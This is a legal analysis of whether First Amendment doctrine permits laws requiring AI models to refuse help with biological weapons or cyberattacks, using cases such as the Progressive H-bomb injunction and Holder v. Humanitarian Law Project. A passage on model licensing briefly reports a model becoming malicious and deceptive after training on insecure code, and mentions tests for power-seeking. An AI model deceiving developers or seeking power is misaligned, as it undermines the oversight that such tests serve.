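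Few courts appear to have ruled on whether section 842(p) complies with the First Amendment. One early prosecution, of a website operator named Austin, ended in a guilty plea in 2002, so the court did not rule on the question. The closest appellate decision concerns an older law against teaching people to use or make explosives for a civil disorder. In *United States v. Featherston* (1972), the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions of Black militants who had taught bomb-making for "the coming revolution". The law's wording also covered teachers who merely had "reason to know" of the planned use, but the court read it as requiring intent or actual knowledge. This suggests that judges see the requirement of intent or knowledge as part of what makes such laws constitutional.

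Paragraph (B) is the existing law closest to the sample assistance offence. Volokh's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* describes it as basically about giving such information to individuals, which is also how a chatbot gives it. An expert could violate it by correcting the failed laboratory step in the second sample request, knowing that the person asking meant to attack people with the result. A lecturer who gave the student's textbook answer would not violate it, because she would not know of any planned crime. The section does not help against cyberattacks, since exploit code is not an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction as the law defines them.

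### Expert advice for terrorist organisations

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the government's best Supreme Court precedent for restricting technical help. Federal law forbids knowingly providing "material support" to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. Material support includes money and weapons, but also "training" that imparts a specific skill and "expert advice or assistance" that draws on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The helper must know that the organisation is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but need not intend to further any violence.

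The challengers wanted to help with peaceful activities. Some proposed to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group in Turkey, how to use international law to resolve disputes and petition the United Nations for relief. Others wanted to help the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka negotiate and seek tsunami aid. The challengers argued that the law was too vague and that, as applied to them, it punished political speech.

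The government replied that the law regulated conduct and that intermediate scrutiny was enough. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, disagreed. The challengers wanted to speak to the two groups, and the law restricted what they could say, banning advice that imparted a specific skill but not general knowledge. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test than the one for conduct with incidental effects on speech, but did not call it strict scrutiny.

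The Court upheld the law. Roberts reasoned that help with peaceful work could free a group's resources for violence, give it legitimacy that attracts members and money, and damage US relations with allies fighting it. A group could also exploit legal skills, for example by negotiating to gain time to rearm. The Court gave weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive in accepting these predictions. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He would have required proof that the speaker knew or intended that the help would further the group's terrorism.

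*Holder* helps defenders of a mandated refusal because the Court upheld a content-based restriction on technical teaching without requiring that the speaker intend a crime. The Court also distinguished general knowledge from specific skill, which resembles the difference between a textbook answer about a pathogen and advice on one person's failed experiment. It would seem odd if the government could forbid lessons in petitioning the United Nations but not lessons in making a weapon.

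But the decision depends heavily on who receives the help. The law applied only to work done for a designated foreign group or in coordination with it. Anyone could still praise the groups, write independently on their behalf or even join them. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could ban independent speech, even speech that helped terrorists, or extend the same ban to support for domestic organisations. A chatbot's users mostly have no connection to a designated group. *Holder* would strongly support a law that forbade developers to knowingly serve such groups, but it gives much less support to one that makes a model refuse everybody.

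### Volokh's three exceptions

Lower courts have not settled on a single rule for instructions for committing crimes. In 2005, Volokh found appellate decisions that denied protection to speech that intentionally helped with tax evasion, drug-making or contract killing. Other decisions denied it to speech that only knowingly helped with crimes such as bomb-making. Two applied *Brandenburg* to protect even intentional help when the crime was not imminent. Volokh proposed replacing these approaches with a single exception for speech that substantially facilitates crime and meets one of three conditions.

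Volokh is most confident about speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. Such speech has almost no lawful value to those listeners. His example is a retired burglar who explains to an old friend how to open a safe, while sincerely advising him to give up the job. The burglar does not want the crime to happen, but he helps as much as if he did. Volokh would therefore treat knowledge and intent alike in these private conversations.

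His next condition covers published information with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords or social security numbers. He is more tentative about this condition because the line is harder to draw. General knowledge about encryption or drug-making would not qualify. He also contrasts passwords with information about a security vulnerability, which can contribute to scientific and business decisions. Most exploit code would therefore remain protected under this condition, to the extent that it is speech.

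The remaining condition covers information that facilitates extraordinarily serious harm. Volokh's examples are nuclear and biological weapons, and he sets the threshold at tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. He would not ask courts to estimate the likelihood of an attack, because he thinks nobody can do so reliably. He would let the government stop publication even when the speaker means no harm, so some research could continue only with official permission.

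Of the three conditions, only this last one could support a refusal rule for all users, and only for biological weapons. An ordinary cyberattack on a company would fall far short of the threshold. The condition fits the second sample request well, provided that the weapon could kill on that scale and the advice gave substantial help. Volokh thinks that obvious or widely available information does not give substantial help, so the student's textbook answer would be protected.

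The Supreme Court has not adopted this condition, and its prospects look worse than they did in 2005, because Volokh's argument rests on the size of the danger rather than the historical evidence that *Chiles* requires. He also concedes that such restrictions would suppress some valuable science and could hinder work on defences more than they hinder attackers. He replies that judges facing a real threat of mass death would allow the restriction anyway, so they should have a narrow rule ready.

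### A refusal rule applies to innocent users

The table compares the state of mind and the audience that each rule requires with those of an output ban.

| Rule | What the speaker must know or intend | Who receives the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Intends imminent lawbreaking | Anyone likely to act on it |
| Solicitation | Intends a particular crime | The person asked to commit it |
| Aiding and abetting | Usually intends to help, in some states knows of the crime | The person who commits the crime |
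| Section 842(p)(2)(A) | Intends a violent federal crime | Anyone |
| Section 842(p)(2)(B) | Knows that the recipient plans such a crime | A particular person |
| Material support | Knows that the group is designated or engages in terrorism | A foreign terrorist organisation |
| Output ban on AI models | Nothing | Every user |

The fact that helping with a biological attack is already a crime is not enough to justify an output ban. The existing rules target guilty helpers, while the ban also stops answers to vaccine researchers and security testers. Volokh calls such information "dual-use", by analogy with goods that have both lawful and criminal purposes. A shop that sells alcohol to a customer it knows is a minor breaks the law, but a manufacturer that supplies distributors in a college town does not, even though it can be sure some of the alcohol will reach minors. He thinks the First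 Amendment should protect the publisher of a chemistry book for the same reason.

The government could answer that the law need not require a guilty mind here, because nobody goes to prison when a model declines a request. This is partly right, since one purpose of requiring intent or knowledge is fairness to the accused, which a machine does not need. But the requirement also preserves lawful speech for everyone else. In *Smith v. California*, for example, the Court protected bookshop customers by protecting the bookseller. Innocent users lose the same information whether the law threatens a person with punishment or requires a model to refuse. The government's answer is more persuasive if those users can get the information another way, such as through a service that checks laboratories' credentials.

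A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring models to refuse only when a user has revealed a criminal plan. Such a law would resemble section 842(p)(2)(B) and fit the exception Volokh is most confident about. It would place little burden on innocent people, because few of them say they intend to kill. But it would also stop few competent attackers, because they would quickly learn to claim a legitimate purpose such as vaccine research.

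Even this narrower law raises the question of who knows about the plan. A model may receive a message that states the plan plainly and produce a reply that takes it into account, but it is doubtful that this amounts to knowledge. Volokh and colleagues write of AI programs that, "as best we can tell, they have no self to express", and criminal law has so far attributed knowledge only to people and the organisations they form. For libel, Sunstein would look to the state of mind of the person who passes on what an AI wrote. He finds it unclear what it would mean for an AI to produce unprotected speech "on its own".

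A company generally knows what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a safety reviewer reads a conversation about a planned attack and the company lets it continue, the company knows about the plan in the ordinary sense. If no employee reads the conversation, the company may not know about the plan, even though its software processed every word. A rule that depends on knowledge might therefore discourage companies from monitoring conversations. Courts partly counter this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. A statute could go further and treat a company as knowing whatever its filters have flagged, but many flags are false alarms, so that rule would punish some companies for mere suspicion.

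### Whether general knowledge of misuse is enough

Every large AI developer knows that some people will try to misuse its models. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether similar knowledge made social media companies accomplices. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its posts.

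The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had offered the Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its posts with users as they did any other content. Their failure to remove the group was passive, and nothing connected them closely to the nightclub attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court applied the same principles to gun manufacturers and held, again unanimously, that their alleged indifference to sales by rogue dealers did not make them accomplices of Mexican drug cartels.

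A developer would thus rarely become an accomplice just by being generally aware of misuse. But a chatbot is less passive than a social network, since it writes the troubleshooting advice itself and fits it to the user's problem. Under *Taamneh*, a provider could also be liable if it gives routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. A plaintiff might count a model with exceptional biological skill among such goods, but the developer would still have to know something about the customer.

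Both decisions interpreted statutes and the common law of complicity, and neither applied the First Amendment. Congress could pass a new law holding developers responsible for misuse they should have foreseen. A court would then have to decide whether the Constitution permits liability for speech based on foreseeability alone, a question *Rice* left open.

The safeguards duty comes close to raising that question, since it penalises a developer for inadequate precautions against misuse by people it does not know. Its defenders would have to justify it as a regulation of product design, because complicity law would help them little. The two licences are even further from complicity law. A regulator that refuses to approve a model, or to let a company export it, acts before any user has asked for anything, so there is no request made with criminal intent to which the speech could be integral.

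### Lawsuits over violence

Families of victims have begun to test these questions in civil courts, as in the widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) describes a case, apparently about the same events, in which ChatGPT allegedly "aided and abetted" a university mass shooting. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in its defence, and the case was still at an early stage in July 2026.

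The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, claims in a suit filed in California in December 2025 that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid delusions about her. That allegation concerns encouragement more than technical help. It would be hard to prove incitement under *Brandenburg*, because the estate would have to show that someone intended the words to produce imminent violence.

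The plaintiffs in such cases have reason to prefer negligence and product liability to aiding and abetting. To prove that OpenAI was an accomplice, they would need evidence that it knew what a particular user was planning, such as an internal alert that an employee had read. To prove negligence, they need only show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and taken better precautions. Negligence is easier to prove but harder to reconcile with the First Amendment, because the plaintiffs would be asking a court to impose the foreseeability standard that the Fourth Circuit warned against. So far, these cases are also only loosely connected with weapons information. The case for requiring a chatbot to refuse is strongest for expert help that almost nobody else would give, whereas a claim that it helped someone choose a time and place for a shooting involves easily found information.

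## Prior restraint and the H-bomb article

The rules on incitement and complicity apply to people who have already spoken, whereas an injunction or a licence requirement is a prior restraint, which applies before anyone has received the words. A government that fears biological weapons has reason to prefer prior restraints, since a penalty after an attack protects none of its victims. But courts distrust them more than almost any other control on speech. An American court came closest to accepting one for weapons information in 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

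### The rule and its exceptions

The modern rule on prior restraint began with a case against the *Saturday Press*, Jay Near's Minneapolis scandal sheet, which accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. Its issue of October 15, 1927 attacked the police chief for keeping the paper off newsstands, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*. The county attorney sued under a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper" as a public nuisance. An editor who kept publishing could spend a year in jail for contempt.

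The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in 1931 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, and that defamed officials could sue for libel afterwards. He allowed a few exceptions, and thought nobody would question that a government at war could stop publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". An enemy can act on such information at once, and it soon goes out of date.

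Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. Justice William Brennan noted that the United States had apparently never before tried to stop a newspaper from publishing information the paper already had. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a short unsigned opinion, the Court repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity and found that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying this one.

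The best-known test from the case comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. He thought publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he could not say it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat this as the Court's own standard, as many lawyers do, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. Justice Hugo Black went further and wrote that allowing any injunction against the publication of news would "make a shambles of the First Amendment". White and Justice Thurgood Marshall both stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions, which left open what the Court would do if it had.

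The Court has been less hostile to licensing systems, provided that they follow strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state censorship board, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction. It accepted that a state could require films to be submitted in advance, but only if a censor who refused a licence promptly went to court and proved that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief, and the court had to decide quickly. The Court reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, and that many exhibitors would give up a film rather than pay for a lawsuit.

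### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors hired Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, to write about the secrecy around their production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Morland (2005) later described reading encyclopedia entries, including one by Edward Teller, a physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. With a $500 travel allowance, he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He also showed sketches to scientists and drew conclusions from their reactions.

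Morland hoped that a clear description would make the bomb look like an ordinary industrial product and so help the case for disarmament. He also came to see the article as a chance to challenge the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in court. The Act defines restricted data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government seek an injunction.

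Information can be restricted data even if it never came from a government file. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that the government did not need to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it. The law would therefore cover a bomb design as soon as a private citizen worked it out, even if he did so alone.

George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the design, received a draft and sent it to Washington. The editors also sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials offered to help rewrite the passages they considered secret, as the trial judge, Robert Warren, recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8. Warren issued a temporary restraining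 order the next day.

The two sides argued mainly through affidavits (sworn written statements). The Secretaries of State and Defense predicted that the article would help spread thermonuclear weapons. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. For the magazine, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that a physicist could derive everything in the article from well-known principles. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes a reply that the published material "does not compel the derivation" of the whole design. Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at another government laboratory, also disputed the government's claims.

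Nobody cross-examined these experts. Warren considered appointing a neutral panel to advise him but decided it would only add more opinions. Some of the hearings were closed, and Morland and the editors could not attend those because they had refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could write. Their lawyers could not tell them what had happened there.

### Judge Warren's reasons

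Warren accepted that some of the information in the article was already public but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise the relevant facts and ask the right questions. On this view, an accurate synthesis could be dangerous even if some of its parts were already in print.

Judge Warren did not think the article would let a private person make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it requires large industries and many specialists. He feared that a medium-sized country could use the article as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner. Other countries might succeed eventually anyway, but he thought a delay could matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction.

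He thought the article differed from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no statute had specifically covered them. He also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy.

His central argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that publishing the technical passages in peacetime was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime, and that the government had met Stewart's test.

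Warren was reluctant to issue an injunction he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He offered the parties mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report from the time, describes how this last-minute plea for voluntary censorship failed. On March 26, 1979, Warren barred the magazine from publishing the restricted data in the article.

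### How the case ended

In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on hydrogen bombs on an open shelf of the Los Alamos library. The magazine cited that report and another from the same shelves when it asked Warren to lift the injunction. The government agreed that one of them revealed the concepts it was trying to protect, but said that officials had declassified both by mistake. In June, Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He was also not persuaded by newspaper articles that touched on the same ideas, which he considered speculative and far less complete.

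The lawsuit itself also revealed information. In April, a group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had tacitly confirmed in its court papers that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could otherwise have known from unclassified sources. Morland followed the dispute for hints about his errors and made a list of corrections.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a long letter to a senator setting out what he had deduced from public material. The government obtained an order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it, but another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it on September 16. The government dropped both cases as moot. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), "dismissed".

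Morland's article appeared in the November issue of The Progressive, which printed a page of corrections a month later. Its editors wrote in the magazine that they were convinced they would have won on appeal and that the government had dropped the case for that reason. The Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. It remains disputed whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since then.

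### What the decision is worth as precedent

Parker (2009) wrote in *United States v. Progressive Inc* that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent" for court decisions on classified information, but it is precedent only in the sense that a later judge may find it persuasive. Mark and Scher state that it does not bind courts beyond Warren's own jurisdiction, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges in the same district either. The ruling was also preliminary, so the government had to show only that it would probably win.

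Warren's reasoning has a serious weakness on immediacy. Stewart had asked whether harm would "surely" follow, directly and at once. Warren found that the article "could" help a country move faster. That country would still have to build the necessary industry, make the weapon and decide to use it, but Warren treated the faster progress as the immediate injury. If faster progress is enough, almost any useful fact about weapons could meet the test.

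The disparity-of-risk argument also has no clear limit. It compares the worst outcome on each side without accounting for how likely either is, so a government could use it whenever it could describe a terrible enough event, perhaps even to block a chapter in a microbiology textbook.

Judges may follow Warren anyway. The *Washington Post*, which had resisted an injunction in 1971, urged the magazine not to publish the article, and many editors expected the government to win. Brennan had also left open in 1971 whether the destructive power of modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Two congressional subcommittees later examined the restricted-data rules and left them in place. No appellate court has upheld or rejected those rules as applied to a private person's own research. On appeal, the government argued more broadly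 that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all, but no court decided the question.

### From hydrogen bombs to pathogens and exploits

In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists, which urged a settlement, told Warren that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. It said the technique also raised issues that the public badly needed to discuss.

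Warren's view of synthesis is the part of his opinion that would most help a government defend a restriction on AI models. A model can collect scattered facts, discard the irrelevant ones and give a clear answer to someone who lacks the skill to do so. The state frontier AI laws exempt information that is already public in "a substantially similar form", and a developer might argue that this includes any answer whose parts are public. Warren rejected a similar argument from the magazine. His phrase "ticket to by-pass blind alleys" also fits laboratory troubleshooting, since a person who asks why a step failed wants to avoid months of failed attempts. The student's textbook answer differs because it neither reveals a new concept nor solves a practical problem.

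The government would have no comparable statute, however. Outside export control, Congress has never declared privately developed information about pathogens secret from the moment it is created. Officials can impose secrecy orders on patent applications, but most biologists never apply for a patent. But Warren wrote that he would have issued the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the importance White and Marshall attached to the lack of a statute in 1971, and an appellate court might well reject it.

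Congress could pass a biological version of the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher consider the Act a ready model for classifying dangerous AI research, but they warn that courts would accept the resulting restraints only with hard evidence of danger. For nuclear weapons, the government could point to bombs that had already destroyed cities.

The comparison is also limited because the injunction covered only technical passages in a single manuscript, which Warren had read and experts on both sides had analysed. An output ban would apply to a vast number of answers that do not yet exist, so no judge could examine them in advance. The software or employees deciding what to block would have to work from a general description such as "instructions for making a biological weapon".

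Warren feared proliferation by states, whereas the case for restricting AI models rests largely on the threat from individuals and small groups. This difference could help either side. A small group that could make a biological weapon without a national industry might act sooner than a government building hydrogen bombs, so the harm would be more immediate. But harm that depends on an unknown person having the necessary skill, materials and intent is harder to prove than harm from a foreign government already known to want the bomb.

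The wartime exception applies differently to cyberattacks. Exploit code for an unrepaired flaw in a hospital network or power grid resembles the sailing date of a troopship, because an enemy can use it at once and it loses most of its value when the owner repairs the flaw. A short order delaying publication until the repair might therefore be easier to defend than a permanent one. But few such flaws threaten mass death, and many cyberattacks cause losses that money can compensate, so the disparity of risk is much smaller. Publication can also lead to faster repairs. Stopping an AI agent from breaking into a network is hardly a prior restraint, since the intrusion is not speech.

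How a developer distributes its model affects whether the damage is irreparable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, just as nobody could recall Morland's article. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour the same day. Users still have the answers it already gave, but each answer went to one person rather than to the public.

### Which of the five kinds of law are prior restraints

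The Supreme Court's usual definition of prior restraint, which Mark and Scher quote from *Alexander v. United States* (1993), covers "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" before they occur. In that case, the government had seized a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas after convicting the owner of obscenity and racketeering offences. The Court held that the seizure was punishment for past crimes, not a prior restraint, because he could still open a new shop and sell lawful material. The definition depends on who acts and when, and a law can do great damage to speech without being a prior restraint.

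| Kind of law | When the government intervenes | Is it a prior restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | After a forbidden answer | Probably not, unless a court orders the developer to block answers in advance |
| Assistance offence | After someone knowingly helps | No |
| Safeguards duty | After precautions prove inadequate | Usually not, but possibly if the law prescribes a filter or an official must approve it |
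| Release licence | Before the public can use the model | Yes, if releasing the model is speech or closely connected with it |
| Export licence | Before a transfer to a foreign national | Yes, at least where it covers information that people use to communicate |

A developer could argue that the output ban should be treated like a licensing requirement, because the only practical way to obey it is to install a filter that examines each answer and deletes the forbidden ones before anyone sees them. Maryland's film board also screened material before the public saw it, but the filter works in a fraction of a second and gives no reasons. No judge decides whether a deleted answer was unprotected, and the user may never learn what it contained.

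*Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004) gives this argument some support. Pennsylvania had required internet providers to block websites containing child pornography. In blocking about 400 such sites, the providers also cut off more than a million innocent ones. A federal trial judge struck down the law, partly because it operated as a prior restraint. Officials could have a site blocked without first proving in a hearing with both sides present that its contents were illegal.

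The government would reply that an output ban is an ordinary prohibition that punishes violations afterwards. Newspapers employ lawyers who remove libellous sentences before publication, but libel law is not considered a prior restraint. An editor who thinks the lawyer is too cautious can print the sentence and defend it in court. A developer could likewise let its model answer and argue at trial that the ban was unconstitutional. Someone who violates an injunction usually lacks this defence, because a court can punish them for contempt even if the injunction is later held invalid.

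The government's reply fits the Supreme Court's definition better, so an output ban that lets the developer choose how to comply would probably not be a prior restraint. It might be one if the statute required a particular filter or let an official supply a list of forbidden topics. The developer could not then choose to publish a borderline answer and accept the legal risk, which would make the law more like the arrangement in *Pappert*.

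Enforcing a ban can also lead to a prior restraint. Suppose a state attorney general asks a judge to order a company to block all answers about a certain pathogen while a lawsuit is pending. That order would be a classic prior restraint even though the statute was not, and the state would face the heavy burden from the Pentagon Papers case. Courts are more willing to forbid a speaker from repeating particular statements after a full trial has shown that those statements are unprotected.

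A developer that lost the prior-restraint argument could still demand a strict justification for the output ban, because the ban singles out speech based on its subject.

### Licences for releasing models

The release licence fits the definition most clearly, because it forbids a developer from releasing a model until an official agrees. Mark and Scher propose such a system, which they call "approval regulation". It could cover training a model, publishing its weights and offering access to it online. They draw on three existing agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design before a company can manufacture it, drug regulators review a medicine at several stages, and nuclear regulators require permission both to build a reactor and to operate it.

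Licensing systems for aircraft, medicines and reactors are not called prior restraints, because those products are not speech. If a court decides that model weights are not speech either, and that releasing a model has no close connection to expression, the licence needs little constitutional defence. The rest of the argument matters only if the court finds such a connection, as the judges did in *Bernstein* with encryption software.

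Mark and Scher expect the licence to survive even then. They consider approval regulation very different from censorship because its tests would check for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving developers, and for abilities that people could misuse. Their example of censorship is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. In their view, preventing a model from producing bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct than to banning speech. They expect agency procedure to be a larger obstacle than the First Amendment, because officials write rules slowly and AI changes fast.

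They also describe the objections fairly. Most models act by producing text, so a test of a model's conduct is often a test of what it writes. Training a model to pass may unintentionally change its other answers. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. They accept that monitoring for biological threats will probably require filtering by content.

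That concession weakens one possible defence of the licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city did not have to follow *Freedman*'s procedures when it required park permits for all large gatherings, regardless of their message. A rule requiring a licence for every model above a certain amount of computing would be similarly neutral about which developers must apply. It would stop being neutral if the regulator refused a licence because a model would explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

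If *Freedman* does apply, good procedure may not be enough. Mark and Scher list four procedural safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. But Maryland's censors could ban a film only by proving that it was unprotected, usually because it was obscene. The safeguards made a court settle that question quickly but gave the state no new reason to ban protected films. A regulator that refused to license a model would also need a valid reason under the First Amendment. Preventing troubleshooting advice for a weapon might be one, but the refusal would also suppress the model's answers about tax, poetry and ordinary biology.

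The government could argue that it is delaying the model's lawful answers rather than forbidding them, since the developer can add safeguards and apply again. This argument is stronger for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for one with open weights, where reliable safeguards may not exist and a denial could be permanent.

The time needed for review would also be a problem, because testing a powerful model may take weeks, while a censor can watch a film in an afternoon. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading time limits into it. Officials had 14 days to begin court proceedings, and the courts had 60 more to finish them. A statute with similar deadlines for AI models would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but one with open-ended review would not. Under open-ended review, the bureaucratic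 delays that worry Mark and Scher would become a constitutional problem as well.

It also matters which side must go to court. Under the Senate proposal for a duty of care, the government could block some releases and companies could challenge the decision. *Freedman* placed the burden of going to court on the censor. The Court has since relaxed the rule for some business licences, such as those for adult bookshops, when officials apply neutral criteria and do not judge the content of what the business sells. A decision that the biological information a model can provide is too dangerous would be hard to describe that way. The legally safest design would require the regulator to begin the case and prove the danger, and would allow the release if the regulator missed the deadline. A government that feared a catastrophe would be reluctant to accept that last condition.

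The emergency halting orders in the SAFE AI Act raise the question most directly. A brief halt while a court considers evidence of a specific danger is close to what *Freedman* allows. A months-long order based only on an official's judgement would resemble the injunction in the *Progressive* case, but without even the hearing that Warren held.

### Informal pressure and the voluntary review of 2026

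Officials can stop speech by applying pressure instead of issuing an order, and the Supreme Court has treated some of that pressure as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and gave the lists to the police, who then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that the commission had set up an informal system of censorship with none of the safeguards a lawful system would need.

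*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to act, but they may not threaten a company to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's power and tone, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned bad consequences.

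These cases bear on the federal review of new AI models that President Trump established by executive order on June 2, 2026. Developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can examine their cyber capabilities and other security risks. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit. As of late June, the government had not published the review's standards or procedures.

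HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the arrangement is. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but on June 12 the Commerce Department still used export law against it. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A developer has good reason to comply with a request from officials who have recently used such power.

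The invitation to take part would probably not violate the First Amendment by itself. The order makes the review voluntary, and a company may want the government's help in finding security flaws. If officials privately warned a company that a release would bring export controls unless the model refused more questions, the case would be closer to *Bantam Books*. Even then, a challenger would have to show that the officials were trying to suppress speech. The officials could answer that they were concerned about attacks on computer systems. That answer fits an agent that can carry out intrusions better than a chatbot that explains how a flaw works.

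Few people are well placed to bring such a case. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may do better by negotiating than by suing, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill will often agree. Users would have to prove that official pressure, not the developer's own policy, caused a refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed the federal government for the removal of their social media posts failed to show such a link, partly because the platforms had begun restricting similar posts before the officials contacted them. AI developers were refusing weapons requests long before June 2026, so users would face the same difficulty.

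## Export controls on technical knowledge and on AI models

American officials could put so much pressure on Anthropic in June 2026 because export law lets them require licences for information as well as goods. Americans need permission to share some technical knowledge with foreigners, including unpublished methods for producing dangerous pathogens. Until that month, the government was not known to have used this power against a particular AI model. Of the five kinds of law that could make a model refuse, export licensing has the longest history, and courts have usually upheld it when the information went privately to a foreign recipient.

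### How export law covers knowledge

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department controls exports of weapons and of "technical data", the information someone needs to design, build, operate or repair them. The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military purposes, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Commerce's list includes many pathogens and toxins and the technology for producing them. It also includes technology for developing "intrusion software", with exemptions for people who report a security flaw or respond to an attack.

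A person can export knowledge by email, by phone or by showing someone a blueprint. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export counts as a shipment to the foreign national's home country. A Texas laboratory that teaches a controlled production method to a visiting engineer from India has therefore exported the method to India. The rule does not apply when the recipient is an American citizen or lawful permanent resident.

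Two exclusions keep most science outside export controls. Commerce's rules do not apply to published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also exclude the results of "fundamental research", meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions. The State Department has similar exclusions, and both departments exempt ordinary university teaching.

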